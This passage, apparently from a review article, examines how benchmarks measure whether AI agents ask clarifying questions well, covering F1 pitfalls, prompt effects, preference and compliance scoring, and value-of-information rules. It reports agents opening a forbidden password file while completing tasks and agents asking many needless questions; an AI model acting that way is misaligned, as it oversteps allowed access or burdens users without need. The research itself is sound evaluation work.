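ALFWorld-Clarification avoids the imbalance by making about half of its orders unclear, but this creates the opposite problem, because an agent can score well by always asking. Such an agent would have a precision of about 0.5 and perfect recall, so its F1 for asking would be about 0.67. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower, at 0.64, although its reported rates correspond to questions on 15 of 31 unclear orders and only 1 of 39 clear ones. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp scored 0.72 by asking questions on 39 of 42 unclear orders and 27 of 41 clear ones.

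The order changes completely if we assume that each agent would ask at the same rates on a set with IGLU's proportions:

| Agent | F1 for asking, about half unclear | F1 for asking, 13% unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| Always asks | 0.67 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek's unnecessary questions hardly matter when half of the commands are unclear, but they far outnumber the useful ones when most commands are clear. F1 scores for asking therefore can't be compared across benchmarks with different proportions of unclear commands, and they are a poor guide to performance in a real home unless the proportion there is similar. It is safer to report how often the agent asks when the command is unclear and how often it asks when the command is clear. Neither rate depends on the proportion of unclear commands, and anyone can use the two rates to calculate the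 F1 for a different mix.

### Why the ask rate alone misleads

Some studies report an ask rate, which may cover only the unclear commands rather than all commands. For IN3, a set of written requests to a text assistant, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the ask rate as the share of incomplete requests on which the agent asks before answering, which is the same as recall. *CLEAT* separately reports judgement accuracy, which also covers complete requests and counts a decision as right if the agent asks about an incomplete request or goes ahead with a complete one.

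Suppose two assistants each get 100 requests, half of them incomplete. Both ask for clarification on 43 of the 50 incomplete requests, so both have an ask rate of 86%. The first also asks for clarification on 10 complete requests, and the second on 45, so their judgement accuracies are 83% and 48%. The ask rate alone doesn't show that the second assistant asks about nearly every request, whether or not it is complete.

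CLEAT trains an assistant to ask when an answer would improve its result. It raised the judgement accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 65.7% to 83.95%, a large improvement that a high ask rate alone couldn't have shown. But judgement accuracy has the same weakness as accuracy on IGLU, because it depends on what share of the requests are incomplete. If 84 of every 100 were incomplete, an assistant that always asked would score as well as the trained one.

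An assistant may also recognise that something is missing but fail to find out what it is. On IN3, the trained assistant recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance.

### How the prompt changes the result

An agent built on a language model also asks more or less often depending on how its prompt describes the option to ask. In ALFWorld-Clarification, the prompt tells the agent to rate how incomplete an order is from 0 to 1 and to ask if the rating reaches a threshold. When the threshold was raised from 0.25 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking, and its recall fell from 0.62 to 0.04. With the same change, DeepSeek asked fewer unnecessary questions, which raised its precision from 0.55 to 0.80, and its recall stayed at 0.98.

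Stoisser and colleagues compared a permissive prompt that encourages questions with a conservative one that discourages them. Five models worked on both the altered tasks and the complete originals, and could ask one question before starting. One set of tasks had two possible columns, and in a second set the request left out how the predictions would be scored.

With the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to ideal on the column tasks, asking questions on 94% of the ambiguous ones and none of the originals. When the scoring rule was missing, several models almost never asked with the same kind of prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 5% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in none. With the permissive prompt, models asked more about the ambiguous tasks, but they also asked many questions about the originals, often pointless ones. On the column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions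 were about style. No model did well on both sets of tasks with either prompt.

An over-asking or under-asking rate depends on both the model and its prompt. If two agents use different prompts, their rates may differ for reasons unrelated to how well they recognise unclear commands. Testing each model with several prompts would show whether one is better at telling clear commands from unclear ones.

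An agent can also notice the problem and not ask about it. In 64% of runs in another condition, where the prompt didn't mention questions, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted in its reasoning or code that the target column was unclear, but its final answer never invited the user to change the choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly noted the problem in only 2% of runs and chose the intended column in 26%. When the prompt offered it the option to ask a question, it chose the intended column in 88%. The offer may have suggested that something was missing, so a benchmark has to make the same offer on clear commands too.

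## How can a score tell whether the agent did what was meant?

Benchmarks usually use task success to judge whether an agent did what the instructor meant, which a label for when a question was needed doesn't show. But an agent can pass a success test without having understood the instructor. It may have guessed the right colour, or the test may be so loose that it accepts the wrong laptop. The agent may also finish the job but go against a wish the instructor never mentioned, for example by making breakfast with the milk the instructor was saving for a cake.

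An agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asks, both on IGLU's F1 score for blocks and on other measures, so only repeated trials can reveal luck. A test that is too loose or a violation of the user's wishes is easier to detect, because a stricter check of the same episode can reveal it.

### The right laptop, or one nearby

Many navigation benchmarks count a run as successful if the agent stops within three metres of the target. Zhao and colleagues consider this too lenient when the agent has to find one particular object. Suppose two laptops are two metres apart and the agent stops half a metre in front of the wrong one. The run still counts as successful because the agent is at most 2.5 metres from the right one.

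The choice of radius can change the result a lot. *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents indirect requests such as "the room feels stuffy". The agent had to work out which object would help and go to it, and could not ask questions. Averaged over three models, success was 34.6% with a radius of three metres, 24.9% with two and 12.0% with one. It fell to 5.5% when the target also had to be visible in the agent's last image. Each scene contained only one suitable object, so confusion between similar objects did not cause the drop. Many of the agents that succeeded under the looser tests had only stopped somewhere near the target. Because distance is measured in a straight line, an agent on the other side of a wall could pass those tests.

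Qian and colleagues also recorded whether the agent named the right kind of object (48.3% of episodes) and whether it ever came within two metres of the target (68.7%). So in at least 20% of episodes, the agent got close to the target without correctly naming the kind of object it was.

A smaller radius doesn't show why an agent failed. *Personalized Instance-based Navigation Toward User-Specific Objects in Realistic Environments* (2024) therefore adds a "category error", the share of episodes in which the agent stops within one metre of an object of the same category as the target. Two agents might both find the right laptop 30% of the time, but with category errors of 50% and 5%. The first usually finds a laptop, though often the wrong one, so it could gain a lot from asking which laptop was meant. The second wouldn't gain much, because it usually finds no laptop at all.

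But an agent can stop at the wrong laptop even when it perceives the scene correctly. *Context-Nav* (2026) reports that some target descriptions fit several objects in the house. The agent needs another viewpoint or outside help to know which one is right. A strict test still counts the wrong object as a failure, which is correct from the point of view of the person who gave the instruction.

*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) removes the walking. The agent reads a description of the target and sees a series of pictures. For each picture, it either decides whether it shows the target or asks a question to an oracle that has a photo of the target. The researchers made the wrong pictures by editing the colour, a feature or the surroundings of an object in a real photo, so they look very similar to the right one. The first wrong decision ends the episode.

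The right picture always comes last, so an agent that rejected everything would make only one mistake per episode. Zorzi and colleagues therefore report the finish rate, the share of episodes with no wrong decisions. Rejecting everything gives a finish rate of 0, and tossing a coin for each of five pictures gives about 3%. Some descriptions are detailed, such as "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand", but others are just "bed". When the description is just "bed", an agent would probably have to ask useful questions to get a high finish rate, because every picture shows a bed. A high finish rate wouldn't show that the agent could find the bed in a house.

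### Wishes that the command leaves out

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents find out how a person likes household tasks done. Its commands, such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast", don't specify this. The agent works in a text simulation of a home, where it can search cupboards, mix ingredients and ask questions in its own words. A language model plays the user, following one of 16 profiles. Each profile contains about 14 preferences, five or six of which apply to a typical task. For example, one user wants non-dairy milk, and another wants the drinks ready before the food.

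For each preference, the researchers wrote a small program that checks the episode and returns "satisfied", "violated" or "inapplicable". If the agent satisfies $p_+$ preferences and violates $p_-$, its preference satisfaction rate is

$$\frac{p_+}{p_+ + p_-}$$

Suppose a user asks for tea and toast and has five preferences that apply: iced tea, no sugar, whole-grain bread, butter on the toast, and drinks before food. (This user is invented, but the preferences resemble those in ADAPT.) An agent serves hot tea without sugar, followed by whole-grain toast without butter. It satisfies three preferences and violates two, so it scores 3/5 = 0.60. A preference about brewing coffee would not apply, so it would not change the score.

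Another agent makes perfect toast but forgets the tea. ADAPT counts all preferences about an unfinished part of the task as violated, so this agent scores 2/5 = 0.40, even if it asked how the user likes tea and got a clear answer. The rate also weights every preference equally, so leaving out the herbs lowers the score as much as using cow's milk for someone who avoids dairy.

Patel and colleagues compared several versions of one language model on users that had played no part in training:

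| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Decides for itself, untrained | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Decides for itself, trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Knows all preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

The agent that never asked still satisfied more than a quarter of the preferences, simply because its usual way of cooking happened to suit the user. The agent that knew everything still violated about a third. In one kind of failure, it fetched the butter, toasted the bread and then forgot to butter it. The 50.8% of the agent that always asked is therefore better compared with 65.5% than with 100%. (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, report 56–59% for an agent that asks about a fifth as many questions as the trained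 one.)

### Finished, but against the rules

ADAPT's rate is low whether the agent fails to do the task or does it the wrong way. In their *AM-Bench* tests of software agents, Huang and colleagues score these two failures separately. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means it kept to every constraint in the original command, including any that the researchers removed from the version it received. Success requires both. An agent that sets a folder's access permissions correctly but opens a forbidden password file on the way has completed the task without complying.

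| Command | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |

When the constraint was missing instead of ambiguous, completion was 5.2 points higher and compliance was 41.9 points lower. Compared with the complete command, completion was only 0.5 points higher, but compliance was 94 points lower. Measuring only completion would therefore have revealed no problem with leaving out the constraint. The last row shows why compliance isn't enough either, since an agent that does very little rarely breaks a rule.

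An agent is marked down even for breaking a rule it never saw, because the score describes the result for the user, who ends up with an opened password file either way. The agent could have asked what it was allowed to open, although in these tests it would not have got an answer. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the same agent's average on the complete command. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the constraint was missing, because agents rarely asked in those runs. This estimate is generous, as it rests on the assumption that any question, however vague, brings back all of the missing information.

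A household benchmark could use the same two scores. If the command were "clear the table," one score would measure whether the table was empty, and the other whether the agent had thrown away a half-finished crossword.

### Most of the order right

In one *AmbiBench* task for phone agents, the user wants a Filet-O-Fish meal from McDonald's with a medium Coke Zero and no ice. The complete instruction includes all of these details, the incomplete one includes only the Filet-O-Fish meal, and the ambiguous one is "Order a hamburger meal." The benchmark measures requirement coverage, the share of the user's requirements that the agent met, and success, which means meeting all of them. An agent that orders the right meal with an ordinary Coke and ice has met one of the three requirements, so its coverage is 33% and its success is 0.

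Coverage shows how close an agent came, but an agent can get much of its coverage by guessing, even when its success rate is zero. AutoGLM and MobileAgentV2, which could not ask questions, had a success rate of zero on the ambiguous instructions. *AmbiBench* therefore also measures what share of the missing requirements an agent obtained through valid questions. Fairy did best, obtaining 17.7% on average.

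To make lucky guesses less likely, the designers also made sure that a hidden requirement never matches the app's default setting. If the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This prevents an agent from succeeding by leaving the default selected. But real customers often want the default, so the benchmark overstates how often a guess goes wrong. An agent that had learned to avoid defaults would also have an unfair advantage.

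In a small follow-up test, the researchers reran incomplete instructions on which Fairy had succeeded, this time with questions switched off. Success fell from 100% to 0%, and coverage from 100% to 23.8%. Some decline was likely in any rerun because they had picked only successful tasks, but a fall to zero is strong evidence that the answers to Fairy's questions had mattered.

### Same scene, same words, different intent

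Avoiding defaults makes guessing harder, but some other fixed habit could still pay off. Matched trials rule this out. A benchmark would give the four-blocks command several times, with the same words and the same blocks on the site, and change only the colour that the instructor wants. Until the agent gets an answer, everything it sees and reads is identical in every trial, so its probability of building in red is also identical. If the trials cover each of $m$ colours once, the average success of an agent that doesn't ask is

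$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{c=1}^{m} P(\text{agent builds in colour } c) \le \frac{1}{m}$$

because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. With IGLU's six colours, even an agent that always builds in the most popular one averages only 1/6, while an agent that asks and uses the answers could still average 1. A stricter version would give credit only for getting the whole set right, so a fixed guess would score 0.

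No embodied benchmark seems to score clarifying questions in this way yet. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with clear commands. It tested four models that control robot arms by changing which object the instruction named while keeping the scene fixed. In one set of simulated tasks, the models succeeded 98–100% of the time with the original instructions. When the instruction named another object that was visible and within reach, they still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials and for the requested one in only 0.5–13.0%. Two of the models did much the same on real robots.

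The likely reason is that robot training data often pair a scene with a single task, so a model can infer the task from the picture alone. One model still completed 87% of the original tasks in this set when the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence. The models processed the words, since a simple classifier could identify the newly requested object from their internal activity, but this information rarely determined which object the arm picked up.

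An agent could ignore an answer in the same way. It might ask "Which cup?", hear "the blue one", and take the red one it was going to take anyway. If the instructor usually wants the red cup, the success rate would hardly show the problem. A benchmark could detect it by keeping the scene, command and question the same and changing the answer from "blue" to "red".

Researchers can also keep the intent fixed and change the words. Qian and colleagues wrote each of their indirect requests in four styles, from formal to emotional. Each model succeeded in about a quarter of episodes, but it succeeded with all four versions of only 5.6–9.6% of requests. That is more than the roughly 0.4% expected if success were pure chance. Still, for most requests on which a model succeeded at least once, it failed with another wording.

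### What the instructor doesn't know

All of these tests assume that the instructor knows what they want and could explain it if asked. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines software and research tasks where this isn't so. In its example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries them. The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice. Asking the user whether they want a retry module wouldn't help, because they would say yes.

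Liu and colleagues distinguish the stated requirements, which come from the user's partial understanding, from the true requirements of the task, which they fix before the episode starts. The agent's own working estimate of the true requirements is what they call the inferred requirements. If $r_i(x)$ is 1 when the finished work $x$ meets true requirement $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the outcome is

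$$U(x; R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x)$$

The score is 1 only if the work meets every requirement in the set $R$. An agent shows outcome alignment if it scores 1 when the user's instruction covers only part of $R$.

The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 tasks with five true requirements each. Each task's partial instruction covers at most two of these, and the agent can discover the others from the project's files or by running experiments. The researchers compared three conditions: a full instruction, the partial instruction with a prompt to treat it as evidence of what the task needs, and the partial instruction with a prompt to treat it as complete.

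GPT-5.6-Sol met all five requirements in 64.1% of tasks with the full instruction, 10.9% when it treated the partial instruction as evidence, and 3.1% when it took the partial instruction literally. The eight strongest models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower when treating the partial instruction as evidence than with the full instruction. After a failed attempt, a simulated user reported a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent could try again. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 29.7% after four attempts.

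The literal condition helps separate inference from luck, because it shows how many unstated requirements an agent meets without looking for them. The eight models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first attempt when they treated the instruction as evidence.

Outcome alignment differs from intent fidelity. Suppose an instructor tells a household robot to microwave soup in a bowl that has a metal rim. A robot that does so has done what the instructor meant, but the instructor would have wanted another bowl if they had noticed the rim. To score outcome alignment, someone has to decide in advance what the task requires. That is easy when nobody would want the outcome, such as sparks in a microwave or a double charge. It would be a mistake for preferences about an omelet, because the benchmark's designers would be replacing the user's taste with their own.

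### How much of the gap do questions close?

TiGanEval's full instruction and ADAPT's fully informed agent both show what an agent can do when it isn't missing any information. With that result, and the result when the agent has to guess, one can calculate how much of the loss its questions recover:

$$\text{recovered gap} = \frac{S_{\text{ask}} - S_{\text{guess}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{guess}}}$$

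In an invented example, an agent succeeds in 35% of episodes when it has to guess, 62% when it may ask, and 80% when it gets the full command. The recovered gap is $(0.62 - 0.35)/(0.80 - 0.35) = 0.27/0.45 = 0.60$, so asking recovers 60% of the success rate lost to missing information. In ADAPT, the agent that asked before every action also had a recovered gap of $(50.8 - 28.6)/(65.5 - 28.6) = 0.60$, while the agent trained to ask had a recovered gap of 0.39.

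All three rates must come from the same agent, but DialFRED compared its agent with a different one that never asked. Even when the rates do come from the same agent, the ratio hides poor motor skill. A clumsy robot that succeeds in 10% of episodes when guessing, 16% when asking and 20% with the full command also has a recovered gap of 0.60, but its questions help in just six episodes out of 100. This problem can be large. When Qian and colleagues named the target object outright, one model's success rose from 28.0% to 44.8%, so more than half of its attempts still failed even though it no longer had to work out what kind of object the person meant.

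Answers that reveal the route inflate the recovered gap. They could push it above 1, because the full command describes the target but not the route. If the agent in the illustration reached 85% with directions, its recovered gap would be 1.11. CoIN avoids this by forbidding questions about the route.

The full command may also help just because it is longer. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed unnecessary details from 1,303 household commands, such as shortening "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Human reviewers confirmed that the short versions were still clear and had the same meaning. Yet the success rates of six agents fell by an average of 19.65% relative to the longer commands. A drop of that size would take the agent in the illustration from 80% to about 64%, more than a third of the way down to the score for guessing. Researchers could check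 for this effect by adding a fourth condition, in which the command is as short as the unclear one but includes everything essential.

Estimating the ratio precisely also takes many episodes, because errors in all three rates affect it. With 100 separate episodes per condition, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.60 in the illustration would run from about 0.35 to 0.85. A benchmark of that size couldn't reliably distinguish this agent from one whose questions recover half the gap.

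## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent whose questions recover much of the gap may still ask too many, like the ADAPT agent that asked before every action. Whether a question is worth asking depends on what its answer could change and how much it burdens the instructor. The value of information measures both in the same units.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the calculation for agents built on language models. The agent has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each thing $\theta$ that the instructor might mean. $U(\theta, a)$ is how much act $a$ is worth if the instructor meant $\theta$. The best act now has the expected value

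$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

A question $q$ gets answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$, and the answer changes the belief to $b_y$. The value of the question is the expected value of the best act after the answer, minus that of the best act now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent should ask if the value of the answer exceeds the question cost $c$. If the agent's beliefs are sound, this value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and do what it was already going to do.

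### What the colour is worth

Suppose the follower in the four-blocks example gives blue a probability of 0.6, red 0.3 and green 0.1, based on what it knows of the instructor's habits. A correct row is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the follower acts now, it should build in blue, which is worth 0.6 on average. If it asks "Which color blocks?" and gets a true answer, it builds the right row and ends up with $1 - c$, where $c$ is the cost of asking. It should therefore ask if $c$ is less than 0.4.

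A narrower question is worth less. If the follower asks "Are they blue?", the answer is "no" four times in ten. The follower then builds in red, which is right three times out of four. Its probability of success is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$, so the question is worth asking only if it costs less than 0.3.

Suppose a wrong row also causes a loss of 0.5, perhaps because it wastes blocks. Acting is then worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the threshold for the full question rises to 0.6. A bigger loss raises the threshold further, up to a maximum of 1. It reaches 1 at a loss of 1.5, when building in blue is worth nothing on average and the follower would do just as well to leave the site alone.

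The threshold is lower when the instructor can correct mistakes. Suppose the follower builds a wrong row, the instructor names the right colour, and the follower rebuilds the row with no lasting loss. If the correction has a total cost of $k$ to both of them, acting is now worth $0.6 + 0.4(1 - k) = 1 - 0.4k$.

| After a wrong row | Value of building in blue | Ask if the question costs less than |
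|---|---|---|
| Nothing further happens | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| There is a loss of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The instructor corrects it at cost $k$ | $1 - 0.4k$ | $0.4k$ |

The follower needs a correction only in the four cases out of ten where it guessed wrong, but asking every time would add a question in all ten. A question that costs half as much as a correction is therefore not worth asking here.

This assumes that the instructor notices every mistake. If the instructor notices only half of them and $k$ is 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If nobody can undo the act, as with slicing a tomato, the agent has to count the full loss.

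The follower is equally unsure of the colour in all three rows of the table. A rule such as "ask when confidence is below 70%" would make it ask in every case, whatever a mistake or a question costs. ELBA's fixed entropy threshold has the same weakness.

### Information that changes nothing

Many agents choose questions by expected information gain, which is the amount by which an answer should reduce the entropy $H$ of the agent's belief:

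$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y p(y)\, H(b_y)$$

In the example, a full answer about colour yields 1.30 bits. Suppose the follower is also unsure whether the row is meant to be a fence, a bench, a wall or a shelf, and considers all four equally likely. An answer about purpose yields 2 bits, so an agent that maximizes information gain would ask about purpose first. It would do so even if it would build the same blue row after any of the four answers, in which case the value of the information is zero.

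*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that a question has no positive information value if its answer does not change the agent's belief, its authorization, or the value of later actions. Including authorization is useful because a household robot may be certain that the half-finished crossword on the table is rubbish and still have good reason to ask before throwing it away, if its rules require consent.

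Information gain works better when the agent only has to pick out one object and all mistakes are equally bad. The robot in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses it to choose between similar objects. A vision-language model lists each candidate's colour, shape and other visible attributes, and the robot asks about the attribute that should reduce its uncertainty most. It identified the right object 88.5% of the time on a set of 120 scenes. An earlier model for the same problem, in *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (2021), chooses the question with the highest expected utility, but it derives the utilities from entropy. As described, neither method makes the robot ask more carefully when a mistake would do more damage, such as when it is handling a glass vase rather than a plastic cup.

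### One reward, known to one player

An agent needs a reason to care about the instructor's goal before it can judge whether a question is worth asking, and an assistance game gives it one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human knows $\theta$, which represents what the human wants. The robot can get more reward by learning $\theta$, so it has an incentive to learn even though the designer never rewards learning itself. They also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, without keeping a record of everything the human did.

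In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant in such a game, set in a version of Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible target buildings. The assistant can move, place blocks and break them, but it can't ask questions in words. It learns about the target by watching the human build. In one episode, it built the walls too tall, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. In tests on new houses with a simulated human, the assistant built about 27% of the target and reduced the human's block actions from 200 to 158.

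Nguyen-Hien and colleagues applied the same framework to agents that talk. Their method, REVOIR, from September 2026, needs no training. In ADAPT's household tasks it works like this:

1. A language model lists preferences that the user might have, such as butter instead of oil, and estimates the probability of each from the conversation so far.
2. The model plans the meal on the basis of these beliefs, predicts the result, and estimates what share of the user's preferences it would satisfy. This is the value of acting now.
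3. The model writes several candidate questions and predicts how users with different preferences would answer them. For each answer it updates the beliefs and repeats step 2. The average result, minus the question cost, is the value of asking.
4. The agent asks the best question if that value is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise carries out its plan.

With users it had no information about, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences and asked 2.0 questions per task. The agent that Patel and colleagues fine-tuned to ask satisfied 42.9% and asked 9.5 questions. REVOIR reached 58.8% when its prompt included the test users' profiles among others, and the fine-tuned agent reached 44.1% on users from its training. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask at any time.

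Much of this gain seems to come from something other than the decision rule. The untrained agent in ADAPT asked about as often (2.3 questions per task) but satisfied only 34.3% of preferences. Besides its rule, REVOIR had a prompt that included other users' profiles as examples, and it kept a separate probability for each preference. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%. When it also had to weigh complete profiles against each other instead of single preferences, it satisfied 33.0%, no better than the untrained agent. Every version used the same rule for asking and asked roughly two questions per task, so the rule's success evidently depends on how well the agent represents what the user might want.

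Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the question cost at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. A question is therefore worth asking if it raises expected satisfaction by at least 0.05 percentage points. This means REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated that a third would add almost nothing. Yet an agent that knew all the preferences satisfied 65.5% of them. Some of the gap between that result and REVOIR's may reflect how the two agents plan, but REVOIR probably also underestimated what further answers could add.

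### When the user will object anyway

The simulated user in ADAPT answers questions but never volunteers a correction. To see how corrections affect whether an agent asks for clarification, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. In one condition, the agent's first answer was final. In the other, a simulated user could object to a wrong answer and clarify what they had meant, and the agent could try again.

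They compared REVOIR with a version of itself that maximizes information gain. The only change was to replace the estimated quality of the answer with the agent's certainty about what the user meant. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, ran both. When the user was willing to read and write long messages, the averages per conversation were:

| | Questions, first answer final | Questions, corrections possible | Corrections |
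|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 |
| Information gain | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 |

REVOIR asked less than half as many questions when it could expect corrections, as expected from the block example, and its answers were no worse (0.56 out of 1, up from 0.55). The version based on information gain hardly changed its behaviour, because the possibility of a correction makes a mistake less serious but doesn't make the agent more certain before it answers.

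Allowing corrections did not always save the user work. When the user wanted short messages, REVOIR asked 1.94 questions if the first answer was final. When corrections were allowed, it asked 1.00 and received 1.25 corrections, so the user had to clarify slightly more often in total (2.25 times).

The same experiments tested whether a model would work out the value of a question by itself if it could reason for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, using an ordinary prompt that let it reason and then either ask or answer. Above the "low" level it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other models and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether the user meant something else. These were small models answering factual questions,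 so it is uncertain whether a leading model in a household would do the same.

### How people decide

People seem to weigh uncertainty against cost roughly as the theory prescribes. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Act or Clarify?* with two experiments. In the first, 125 people responded to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When the menu was long, people asked more often if they were unsure of the customer's taste, but uncertainty made no clear difference when the menu was short. Listing everything on a short menu took little effort and was certain to include the right drink.

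The second experiment is closer to the situation of a household robot. Participants read commands such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open a particular cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. With two possible cabinets instead of one, the rating for asking rose by about 20 points, and a third cabinet didn't raise it further. The ratings for acting straight away fell by about 26 points with the second cabinet and another 8 with the third.

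The pattern for asking fits a rule of asking whenever the benefit of an answer exceeds the cost of the question. If the pots are equally likely to be in any cabinet, an answer raises the chance of opening the right one first by 1/2 with two cabinets and by 2/3 with three. Someone who puts the cost of a question well below 1/2 should ask in both cases. The further drop in the ratings for acting is harder to interpret because participants rated each cabinet separately, so a third cabinet may just have spread the same willingness to act over more options.

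People also asked more and acted less when a mistake would be serious, for example when the command was to break down a door with a sledgehammer and there was more than one door. This effect was smaller than the effect of there being any uncertainty at all.

Tsvilodub and colleagues modelled the first experiment with expected regret, the amount a person can expect to lose by taking the best available act now instead of acting with full knowledge. This equals the value of a complete and true answer, so the follower's expected regret for building in blue is 0.4 if a wrong row has no further cost. In their model, the probability of asking is

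$$P(\text{ask}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(\text{regret} - c)}}$$

The best fit had $\tau = 3.6$ and $c = 0.18$. The probability of asking is then about 44% at a regret of 0.11 (the short menu) and about 62% at a regret of 0.32 (the long menu with an unpredictable customer). The people in the experiment shifted gradually towards asking as regret rose, whereas a strict decision rule would switch from never asking to always asking once regret passed 0.18.

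The model fitted the data clearly better than versions that left out either uncertainty or cost. But the experiments varied only the cost of acting, not the cost of asking, so the value of $c$ is inferred from people's choices. A person who fears looking incompetent in front of a boss might have a much higher $c$.

### Raising the stakes

Dong and colleagues tested the decision rule with stakes they set themselves. Their agent played two versions of a guessing game, identifying an animal from a list of 100 in one and a patient's disease from a list of 15 in the other. A correct animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, a question about the animal is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct guess by more than 5 percentage points, while a question about the disease needs to raise it by only more than half a percentage point. The agent did keep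 asking about the disease for several rounds after an agent using a fixed confidence level had stopped.

Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions. The competing methods included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until confidence reached a set level. Dong and colleagues had tuned these methods for each task and each penalty for asking, while their own rule needed no tuning.

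The failures are informative. These are the average scores in the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the price of a question rose:

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asks) |

If the agent's estimates are accurate, the rule should never do worse on average than not asking, because the agent asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question's cost. At a cost of 0.20, the agent lost almost a full point, so it was probably overestimating how much its questions would help. Such errors do little harm when the cost is low.

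### Beliefs, lookahead and stakes

An agent can misjudge whether to ask because its probabilities are wrong. Dong and colleagues asked a language model to state its probabilities and found them reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. In the block example, a follower that gives blue a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6 would not ask a question that lowers its score by 0.1. It would then score 0.6 on average, instead of the 0.9 it would have got by asking. The agent also has to predict how the user will answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the effect of wrong predictions by making the simulated user brush off a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR did not account for such replies, but its advantage largely held.

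Both methods look only one question ahead, which can make an agent guess too early. Suppose the instructor wants a tower in one of four corners, all equally likely. The follower can ask only yes-or-no questions, and it earns 1 point for success and loses 0.3 for each question. "Is it on the north side?" raises the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2. That gain of 0.25 is less than the 0.3 lost by asking, so a follower that looks one step ahead doesn't ask. But a second question, about east and west, would raise the chance to 1. Asking both would earn the follower $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ points, compared with an average of 0.25 from guessing.

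A question's value also depends on when the agent asks it. Asking how many tomato slices to cut loses its value once the agent has cut the tomato. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of this kind all predict this effect, but that earlier work had not measured it.

The agent may also have other things to do than ask or finish the job. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model software agents that can search for the missing information themselves or get on with parts of the task that don't depend on it. Suppose a household robot needs to know how many guests are coming. The number is in the family's messages with probability $p$, and each search finds it with probability $\alpha$ if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

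$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

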